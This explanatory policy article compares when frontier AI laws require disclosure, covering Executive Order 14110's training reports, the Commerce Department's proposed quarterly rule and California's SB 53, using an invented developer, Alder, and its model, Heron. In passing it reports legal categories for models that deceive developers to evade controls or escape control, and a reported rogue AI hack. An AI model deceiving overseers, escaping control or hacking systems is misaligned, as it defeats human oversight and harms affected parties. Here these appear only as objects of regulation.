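# Disclosure at release and disclosure during development in frontier AI laws

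## What is the difference between disclosure at release and disclosure during development?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and since 2023 several governments have required such companies to report on what they are building. A report might cover a model's size, the dangers found in testing, or the company's safeguards. The laws differ in when companies must start reporting.

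A release-time disclosure duty starts when a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company, even a small group of chosen partners. A development-time duty starts earlier, when the developer plans a training run, carries it out, or uses the finished model internally. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took the development-time approach, directing the Commerce Department to require developers to tell the federal government about "ongoing or planned" training (Federal Register, 2023). The order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). SB 53, a California law of September 2025, instead requires developers to publish a report before or at release. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

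### One model, from plan to public

Suppose a company called Alder decides in month 0 to build a model called Heron and releases it to the public in month 17. Real companies can also go a long time between finishing a model and selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased systems, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release.

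| Month | Stage | What Alder does | What a legal duty could ask for here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planned training | Sets a budget and reserves chips | Notice that a large run is coming |
| 4 | Training | Runs the chips for three months | The size of the run and the security around it |
| 7 | Testing | Measures what Heron can do, with some outside evaluators | Test results, including dangerous abilities |
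| 8 | Internal use | Puts Heron to work on its own code and research | What Heron does in-house and who checks it |
| 14 | Limited release | Gives access to forty partner companies | A risk assessment for partners or the public |
| 17 | General release | Opens Heron to anyone | The same assessment, then reports of harm |

In month 0 Alder knows how many chips it will use and for how long. It does not know what Heron will be able to do, so a disclosure duty at this stage can produce little more than a notice of size and security. A developer can learn more during the run by testing partly trained versions of the model. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argued that developers should share early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as internal tests detect them, long before the ability itself arrives. They objected that companies at the time shared such findings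 late, often only at release.

From month 8, Alder uses Heron for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this stage from development proper because the system already works and produces value, but only inside the company that made it. It may also have fewer restraints than the version customers will get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. Under a pure release-time rule, Alder does not have to report any of this. Kwon and Casper found that the European and American rules of 2025 impose most of their duties at external release. They contrast this with older fields such as nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and drug development, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator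 before and during testing.

Under California's SB 53, Heron's release date is month 14, three months before the public can use it. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving Heron to outside evaluators in month 7 therefore doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to the forty partners does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model a roughly similar restricted release in April 2026.

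Real projects may not follow the order in the table. Engineers may use a model while colleagues are still testing it, and a company can keep retraining an internal system without ever settling on a version that an assessor could identify. Some models may never be released, so a rule that starts at release would never apply to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives two reasons why a company might keep its best system to itself: the system can do the work of scarce and expensive AI researchers, and selling access would give competitors the same help.

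### Trigger, content and recipient

Every disclosure rule sets a trigger, which is the event that starts the duty, the content the developer must report, and a recipient, which may be the public, a government office or an outside evaluator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats content and recipient as the two central questions for transparency policy. Pistillo and Stix make separate recommendations on when developers should share information and with whom.

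The choices constrain one another a little, since Alder cannot report test results in month 0, before any exist. Otherwise a lawmaker can combine them freely, and different content may suit different recipients. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that details of current and upcoming training runs go to government alone. Evidence of dangerous abilities, safety incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, but they allow that commercially sensitive material may belong with a government that can keep it secure.

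Early disclosure can inform a government without informing competitors. In the Heron example, suppose one country requires Alder to report its training plans to a government office in month 0 and its test results in month 8, all in confidence. A second country requires only a public report at release in month 14. Only the first country's law gives officials information before release. Birch, an invented rival of Alder's, learns nothing from either law before month 14, because the first country's office keeps the reports to itself and the second country requires no report until then.

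The disclosure lag is the time between a developer reaching a capability internally and a given audience learning of it. Heron has its abilities from month 7. If the office gets the test results in month 8, the lag is one month for the government and seven for Birch. If the only report is the public one, the lag is seven months for both. A single law can therefore create different lags for different audiences.

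A report can be early or late, and it can go to the government or to the public. Only a report that is both early and public changes what Birch knows before release. Even a late public report may tell Birch less than it seems to, because release itself reveals so much. Kwon and Casper list the sources outsiders can use once customers have a product, including user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces no such signals.

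### Why the laws count computation

A law of this kind must cover Heron but not a student project. It usually does this with a threshold on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The 2023 order and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. The threshold determines which models a law covers, but not when the duty starts. SB 53, for example, selects models by their training computation but requires its public report at release.

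*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. If Alder reserves 100,000 of these chips for thirteen weeks and runs them at full speed, the total is about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which puts Heron over the American threshold.

Alder can do that sum in month 0. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "determination time" for the point at which a quantity can be measured. This timing matters because a government can hardly impose a duty on a developer who cannot yet know that the law applies. A threshold based on test scores would leave Alder unsure whether the law applied until month 7, and one based on the number of users would leave it unsure until after release. Of the common measures, computation is the one a developer can estimate before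 training begins, so it suits rules that apply during development. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers could tell, before starting to train, that the law covers them.

Heim and Koessler give further reasons for measuring computation. Models trained with more computation tend to have lower error on their training task, and lower error tends to go with greater ability and so greater potential for harm. The company that supplies the computing can check the amount used without seeing the developer's methods. Computation also costs money, so small firms mostly stay below the threshold.

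Training computation is still a rough proxy, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Computation at the point of use can also substitute for training computation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. *Beyond Training* also surveyed existing thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to computation at the point of use. If Alder built Heron that way, it would fall below both the American and European thresholds, and no computation-based duty would begin at any point.

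Sources also disagree about which computing power counts towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the later fine-tuning that adapts a model usually added around 1 per cent when they wrote. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and any other material modification, so a model can finish its main run below the threshold and cross it months later, perhaps while the company is already using it internally.

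### Why the date matters in a race

Developers of frontier models compete to be first, and how fast and how carefully each one works depends partly on where it thinks the others are. Suppose that in month 10 Birch is deciding whether to spend two more months testing a model, and the latest Alder model it has seen is a year old. If Birch assumes that Alder has made little progress since then, it may think it has time for the tests. If Birch suspects that Alder has a much better model in-house, it may fear that two more months of testing would put it in second place. That suspicion could also be wrong, and Birch could rush to beat a model that does not exist.

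The atomic bomb project is the usual historical example. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of its scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the project's incautious pace. These are participants' judgements in hindsight, so they carry limited weight, but the mechanism is plausible. The same work describes the talk of a "Sputnik moment" and the sudden fall in American technology shares that followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation could have predicted its performance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. It adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and secrecy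 makes estimates of rivals' progress worse.

There are two opposing views on whether rivals should learn of each other's progress as early as possible.

Disclosure during development can make rival firms more willing to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster, which becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety research. Each firm has some reason to hold back if the other does. This arrangement is fragile when internal progress stays hidden until release, because a firm that breaks it can build up a lead before its rival can respond. In Heron's case, Alder would have seven months of undetected advantage. Earlier disclosure shortens that period and so reduces the gain from breaking the arrangement.

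The other expectation is that early disclosure will spur rivals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research. On this view, waiting until release to disclose a model is useful because competitors can't react to a model they don't know about.

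Neither expectation is based on observed behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh's result holds inside a mathematical model, and Charnock and colleagues name a risk without measuring it. Birch's response depends largely on what it believes about Alder. If Birch thinks Alder would slow down in return for restraint, news of Heron's training run is a reason to respond in kind, and perhaps to negotiate. If Birch thinks Alder will continue regardless, the same news is a reason to hurry. A confidential report to a government office cannot spur a competitor that never sees it, and cannot reassure one on its own.

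## What did the 2023 US executive order require companies to report during training?

For just under a year, the United States had a confidential reporting duty of this kind. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most capable models. Commerce sent a first survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent quarterly rule that September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

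### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a frontier model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works in many settings. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to prevent users from misusing it.

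Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The wording was a little awkward because the threshold covered any model that "was trained" with that much computation, but companies also had to report training they had only planned.

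A company had to report on three subjects. The first was "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" a covered model, including the training's physical and digital security. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. Weights are the model's parameter values after training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

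Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model do something harmful or reveal a flaw. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report.

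The order required companies to report this information "on an ongoing basis" but set no timetable. Section 4.2 did not give Commerce the power to delay or forbid a training run. It also did not mention a developer's internal use of a finished model, though officials might have argued that "developing, or producing" covered some internal use.

### Computing clusters

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Such a cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to train one model together. The requirement applied even to a cloud company that rented out its machines and built no models.

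The interim threshold covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Training would take longer in practice because clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

The model and cluster thresholds could apply to different companies. Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, trains Heron on 100,000 A100 chips with a combined rating of about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, under a third of the cluster threshold. Alder would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

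Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies identify any foreign customer that used their machines for a very large training run. Commerce had drafted such a rule by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Under the draft, officials could learn about foreign developers who rented American machines, but not about those who used their own.

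### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers, released a proposed rule on 9 September 2024. The Federal Register published it two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States.

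A company would have had to notify the bureau if it carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months of the notice. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The six-month window would have replaced the order's undefined "intent to develop" with a test that a company could apply using its own schedule.

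The company would notify the bureau by email. The bureau would reply with detailed questions on the order's three subjects and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If a filing was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it. It had seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time. After its last reportable activity, the company had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

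The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that the machines sit in one data centre. It specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, whereas counting the pair as one would halve a model's total.

The Heron project shows how early officials would have learned of a model. This example assumes that month 0 falls on 20 January and that the bureau always sends its questions on the day it receives a notice.

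| Date | Where Alder is | What the bureau would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January (month 0) | Decides to build Heron | Nothing, since the last notice was due five days earlier |
| 15 April | Preparing | Notice of the planned run, with details by mid-May |
| 20 May (month 4) | Starts training | Nothing new |
| 15 July | Still training | Notice of the run in progress, with updated details by mid-August |
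| 20 August (month 7) | Starts testing | Nothing new |
| 15 October | Has used Heron internally since 20 September | Notice covering the end of the run, with test results by mid-November |
| 20 March (month 14) | Releases Heron to forty partners | Nothing new, unless Alder has started or planned another large run |

Officials would know about the run five weeks before it began. They would receive the test results nearly three months after Heron reached its abilities, but four months before any partner could use it. If Alder had instead decided on the run on 20 January and started it that day, the bureau would not have received the first notice until six days before the thirteen-week run ended. Companies usually need more time to prepare a large run, so most would probably have reported in time under the six-month horizon.

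The bureau promised to keep everything it received confidential. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the reports, forbids the government from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. The bureau described the material as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

### Objections to the rule and to its legal basis

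The bureau accepted public comments until 11 October 2024. Two policy groups wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, recommended a registry of large collections of chips and broader quarterly reports that would represent red-team results and safety practices more accurately. It also asked for a confidential channel for employees to report to the government. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended a similar voluntary channel for staff and third parties. Under the proposed rule, the bureau would have relied on companies to report on themselves, and reports from employees would have helped it check what the companies said.

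Opponents had already attacked the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. At a House hearing in June 2024, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo granted that AI was "not tanks and missiles" but placed it with semiconductors, satellites and drones among the technologies that now matter. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which opposes the policy, reports the exchange and adds that the Act exists to raise production when defence goods run short. A reporting duty does not raise production, and AI was not in short supply. An opening statement at another House hearing also objected that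 companies had to surrender sensitive proprietary data such as test results.

Raimondo's reply was thin, but the bureau gave a better one in its September proposal. Besides its powers over production, the Act lets the President require reports "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The bureau argued that makers of military equipment already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can build advanced models and whether those models are reliable and secure. This largely answers the point about shortages, since an industry study does not require a shortage. It is less clear whether a quarterly reporting duty with no end date counts as a study.

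Another objection concerned foreign competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned against hampering American companies with "onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead, as the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) recalled. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If fifteen companies reported, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. If the estimate was right, the paperwork was small for companies of this size, but the estimate does not cover the risk that a company's plans might leak from a government office.

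### What Commerce collected in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security sought the first reports through a mandatory survey, without waiting for the proposed rule. It issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. Raimondo intended the answers to show the government some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of her remarks, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The bureau later called this a "pilot survey" in its press release on the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

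By 30 October 2024, companies had told the Commerce Department about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) has the same sentence, so the two announcements count as one piece of evidence. Officials gave no names, dates or number of companies, and their list of what companies reported leaves out the protection of model weights. When the order ended, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the public knew little about how these confidential exchanges had worked.

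It is also unclear which models the test results described. In its September proposal, the bureau wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Companies may have sent results for smaller models they expected to build on, or for larger ones they had not yet released. The survey could have collected results for either, because it went to companies with plans as well as those with finished models.

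A model may have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations between September 2024 and the order's revocation in January 2025. Official announcements do not identify one, and developers rarely publish their training computation. The threshold was high enough that, for most of the time it was in force, the order served mainly to collect information about companies' next models.

### What a filing could show about who was ahead

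Only the government would have held filings from several competitors at once. Suppose Alder and its invented rival Birch both filed in April. Alder planned a run of 2.5 × 10^26 operations starting in May, and Birch planned one of 1.2 × 10^26 starting in July. Officials would conclude that Alder was likely to finish first and with the larger model. Where a company also had to report its cluster, they could check whether its chips were fast enough for the planned run. The comparison depended on the bureau asking for each run's size and start date, because the quarterly notice only had to identify activities above the threshold, and the rule did not list an exact size or start date among the required topics.

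The comparison could still be wrong about which company would have the better model. If Birch's methods got three times as much from each operation, its run would be equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^26 of Alder's operations, and Birch would have the better model. Neither the order nor the proposed rule listed training methods, data or model design among the required topics. The bureau could have asked about them, since its list of topics was open-ended, but companies would have regarded the answers as some of their most valuable secrets.

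Test results would have given officials some of the missing information after training. But the tests covered dangerous abilities, so a company could lead in ordinary coding or research without an unusual score. Until NIST's guidance took effect, each company also reported results from its own tests. If one company's model passed 60 per cent of its hacking exercises and another's passed 40 per cent of a different set, officials could not tell which model was better at hacking.

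The proposed rule would not have covered some competitors, including a Chinese company such as DeepSeek training on its own machines in China, or an American company whose run stayed just below 10^26 operations. It also did not require companies to report when they began using a model internally. Officials reading Alder's October answers would know that Heron existed and how it had scored in tests, but unless they asked, they might not know that Alder's engineers had been using it for a month to build its successor.

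The bureau wanted the information partly for competitive reasons. It explained in its proposal that the reports would help the government decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models. If officials had seen American companies falling behind, they might have tried to speed them up. Birch would not have seen Alder's filing, but the filing could have affected it through a subsidy or a government contract.

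Rivals and the public were not to receive the filings. They could read the official announcement that companies had reported and the estimate of zero to fifteen companies, but that range was too wide for Birch to learn anything about Alder. The order left the disclosure lag unchanged for everyone outside the government.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that both the proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results stopped on 20 January.

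A second Trump order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "global AI dominance". Where they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed.

Three weeks before the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) showed the proposed rule at the "Final Rule Stage", meaning Commerce planned to issue it next. The department's spring 2025 agenda, published under Trump months after the revocation, still had it at that stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that anyone still meant to finish the rule, since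 such agendas often carry old entries forward. Agencies normally answer public comments when they publish a final rule, and this one was not yet final, so Commerce had not formally answered the comments on it.

Federal policy later turned to voluntary access. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days of access to certain new models before trusted partners receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A compulsory survey may still be legally possible, because the bureau's authority to collect the 2024 reports came partly from Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates powers under the Defense Production Act, and Trump's list of revocations does not include that order.

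## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws reveal, to whom and when?

Eight months after President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, California adopted a state duty that applies later in a model's development. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a public report when a model is released. The largest developers must also report confidentially to a state office on the risks of models they are using internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

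The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the law, describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that across the states up to June 2026, the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed largely matched what companies already did. SB 53 accepts a system card, the safety document that leading companies already published at launch, as its required public report. A company that already published system cards still discloses at launch, but it now breaks the law if it skips a model.

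### When a company becomes covered

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, reaches that point in month 4, when it starts training Heron. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it has, but from then on it must report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

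Alder also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. It can stay silent about Heron for as long as it likes, but it breaks the law if it announces that the unreleased model is harmless when its own tests show otherwise. The ban probably doesn't cover other false claims, such as a hint that Heron is nearly ready, because those concern progress and not danger.

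Most of the law's requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can still count as small. Suppose Alder earned $400 million in the year it trained Heron and earns ten times that in the next. When it releases Heron in March, it must publish only a few basic facts, and it does not have to report internal use to the state until the following January. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a very capable model and stay in this category for years.

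### What the public report contains

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or at release. The report contains mostly what a customer would find on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

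A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

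The release date is the only date the report has to contain. Alder does not have to disclose when it trained Heron, how much computation it used, when Heron gained its abilities or how long its staff have been using it. It does not have to mention any other model. Birch, Alder's invented rival, would learn from the report that Heron exists and something about its dangers, but not whether Heron had gained its abilities seven months or seven days earlier, or whether Alder had already finished a successor.

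Alder doesn't have to give anyone advance notice either. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so Alder can post it at the moment it opens access. No official reviews the report, and there is no waiting period.

A developer must issue a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model it has already released. The law sets no threshold for "substantially", so each large developer chooses its own test and explains it in its framework. If Alder improved Heron every month and judged each update too small to count, Heron could become much more capable over a year without a second report. The Attorney General might object that Alder's test was unreasonable, but could not cite a number in the statute.

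Developers may also redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Developers may seldom need to redact, since the law requires only summaries. Alder could write that Heron "showed increased ability in some hacking tasks" and leave out the score without marking a redaction.

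Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers how they set danger thresholds, protect the weights of unreleased models and manage the risks of internal use. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a change can become public months before a release. If Alder added safeguards for models that can do most of an engineer's work, Birch might guess that Alder had such a model in-house. This would be weak evidence, because companies also revise their frameworks after a lawyer's advice or a change of staff.

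### Which kinds of access count as deployment

The duty to disclose publicly starts when a developer deploys a model. The California Legislature defines "deploy" to include letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is development or evaluation.

Access by even one outside user triggers a report, so the report on Heron is due when Alder releases the model to partners in month 14. Alder's own engineers are not a third party, so internal use never triggers a report, however long or widespread it is. The federal government now invites developers to give it 30 days of early access. This would probably fall under the exclusion for evaluation if officials use the time to test the model.

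It is harder to tell whether a developer has deployed a model when a partner both tests it and benefits from it. Suppose Alder lends Heron to a software firm for six weeks in return for detailed reports of the model's mistakes, and the firm also uses it to finish a product. Whether Alder has deployed Heron depends on which purpose was primary, and Alder makes that judgement first. The law also does not define "third party". It uses the term "affiliate" only for adding up revenue, so it is unclear whether giving Heron to a sister company under the same owner would count as deployment.

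A company can also earn money from a model without deploying it. If Alder's engineers use Heron to write software and Alder sells the software, customers receive Heron's output but no access to Heron. Alder could also use Heron to produce training material for a smaller model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and sell that model. The smaller model would fall below the threshold unless the computation used to produce the material counts towards it, and SB 53 has no provision on whether it does. Customers could then use some of Heron's abilities while Heron itself remained unreported.

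SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A model that Alder built for a secret federal project might therefore reach its users without a public report.

### What the state learns before release

California's SB 53 is a hybrid of disclosure at release and disclosure during development. The Future of Privacy Forum places the law's emphasis on deployment, which is right for disclosure to the public. But large developers must also send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. A developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, without needing its agreement.

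The table applies this system to Heron, using the dates from the earlier comparison with the federal rule. Alder counts as a large developer here and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Where Alder is | What the state office receives | What the public and Birch receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May (month 4) | Starts training | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 August (month 7) | Starts testing, with outside evaluators | Nothing | Nothing |
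| 30 September | Has used Heron internally for ten days | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Nothing |
| 31 December | Still using Heron internally | Summary of any newer assessment | Nothing |
| 20 March (month 14) | Releases Heron to forty partners | The public report | The same report |
| 20 June (month 17) | Opens Heron to everyone | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless Alder has substantially modified Heron |

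Under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, federal officials would have had notice of the run on 15 April, five and a half months before California's office received anything. But California's office could receive risk information first, in a summary at the end of September, whereas Alder's test results would have reached Commerce in mid-November. If Alder chose to report every six months, in June and December, its first summary would reach California at the end of December.

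These summaries are much narrower than the federal filings. They only have to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary could satisfy the law without giving a model's size, training dates or test scores, and it could cover several models without distinguishing between them. The duty applies to "any assessment", so it depends on the company having made one. The framework partly fills that gap. It must describe how the company reviews risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and a large developer that ignores its own framework can face a penalty. But the company writes the framework, and the law does not define "extensively".

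Few people will see the internal-use summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals, but only about safety incidents. SB 53 lets the office or the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, the legislature, the governor or other state agencies, but it doesn't list the summaries. The law doesn't explicitly ban sharing them, but the omission and the need-to-know rule together make a federal handover hard to justify. A reader in Washington would therefore learn about Heron from Alder's website in March, at the same time as Birch.

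### Incidents and employees' warnings

A developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines apply whether or not the model has been released. The reporting form has a field for whether the incident involved internal use, so the state could learn about Heron from an accident in month 9, before any product exists.

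The definition is narrow, however. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, if death or bodily injury results. The remaining category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

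Suppose a foreign government copied Heron's weights in October and nobody was hurt. The government would have caught up with Alder overnight, a major change in the race, but Alder would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless one of the other categories applied. The definition in the law's employee protections is slightly wider and also counts a theft that causes property damage.

SB 53's whistleblower protections create another channel for early disclosure. A developer may not prevent an employee responsible for managing incident risk from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Such a report could inform federal officials about an unreleased model, but only if an employee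 is concerned enough to make one.

### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI, one of the companies with the most at stake, argued that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported on 22 August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A case that the law did not cover followed two and a half weeks later. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. The incident definition makes such gaps likely. If a model breaks into a company's computers, injures nobody and causes $10 million of damage, the harm is far below the catastrophic level. Its developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The 15-day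 deadline is fairly short, but it doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

The dispute on 14 September was about the public reports themselves. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The legal strength of this accusation depends on what happened inside the company. If OpenAI assessed the risk under its framework but left the summary out of its report, the report was incomplete. If it never made an assessment it had promised in the framework, it failed to follow the framework. SB 53 allows a penalty for either.

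The Midas Project could make this complaint because the duty was public and release is a visible event. Anyone can compare a company's promises with what is on its website on launch day. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has sent its quarterly summary, since the summaries are secret and the office doesn't have to publish even a list of who has filed. SB 53 therefore relies on the state to notice violations of its disclosure duties during development, while journalists and campaigners can help police those at release.

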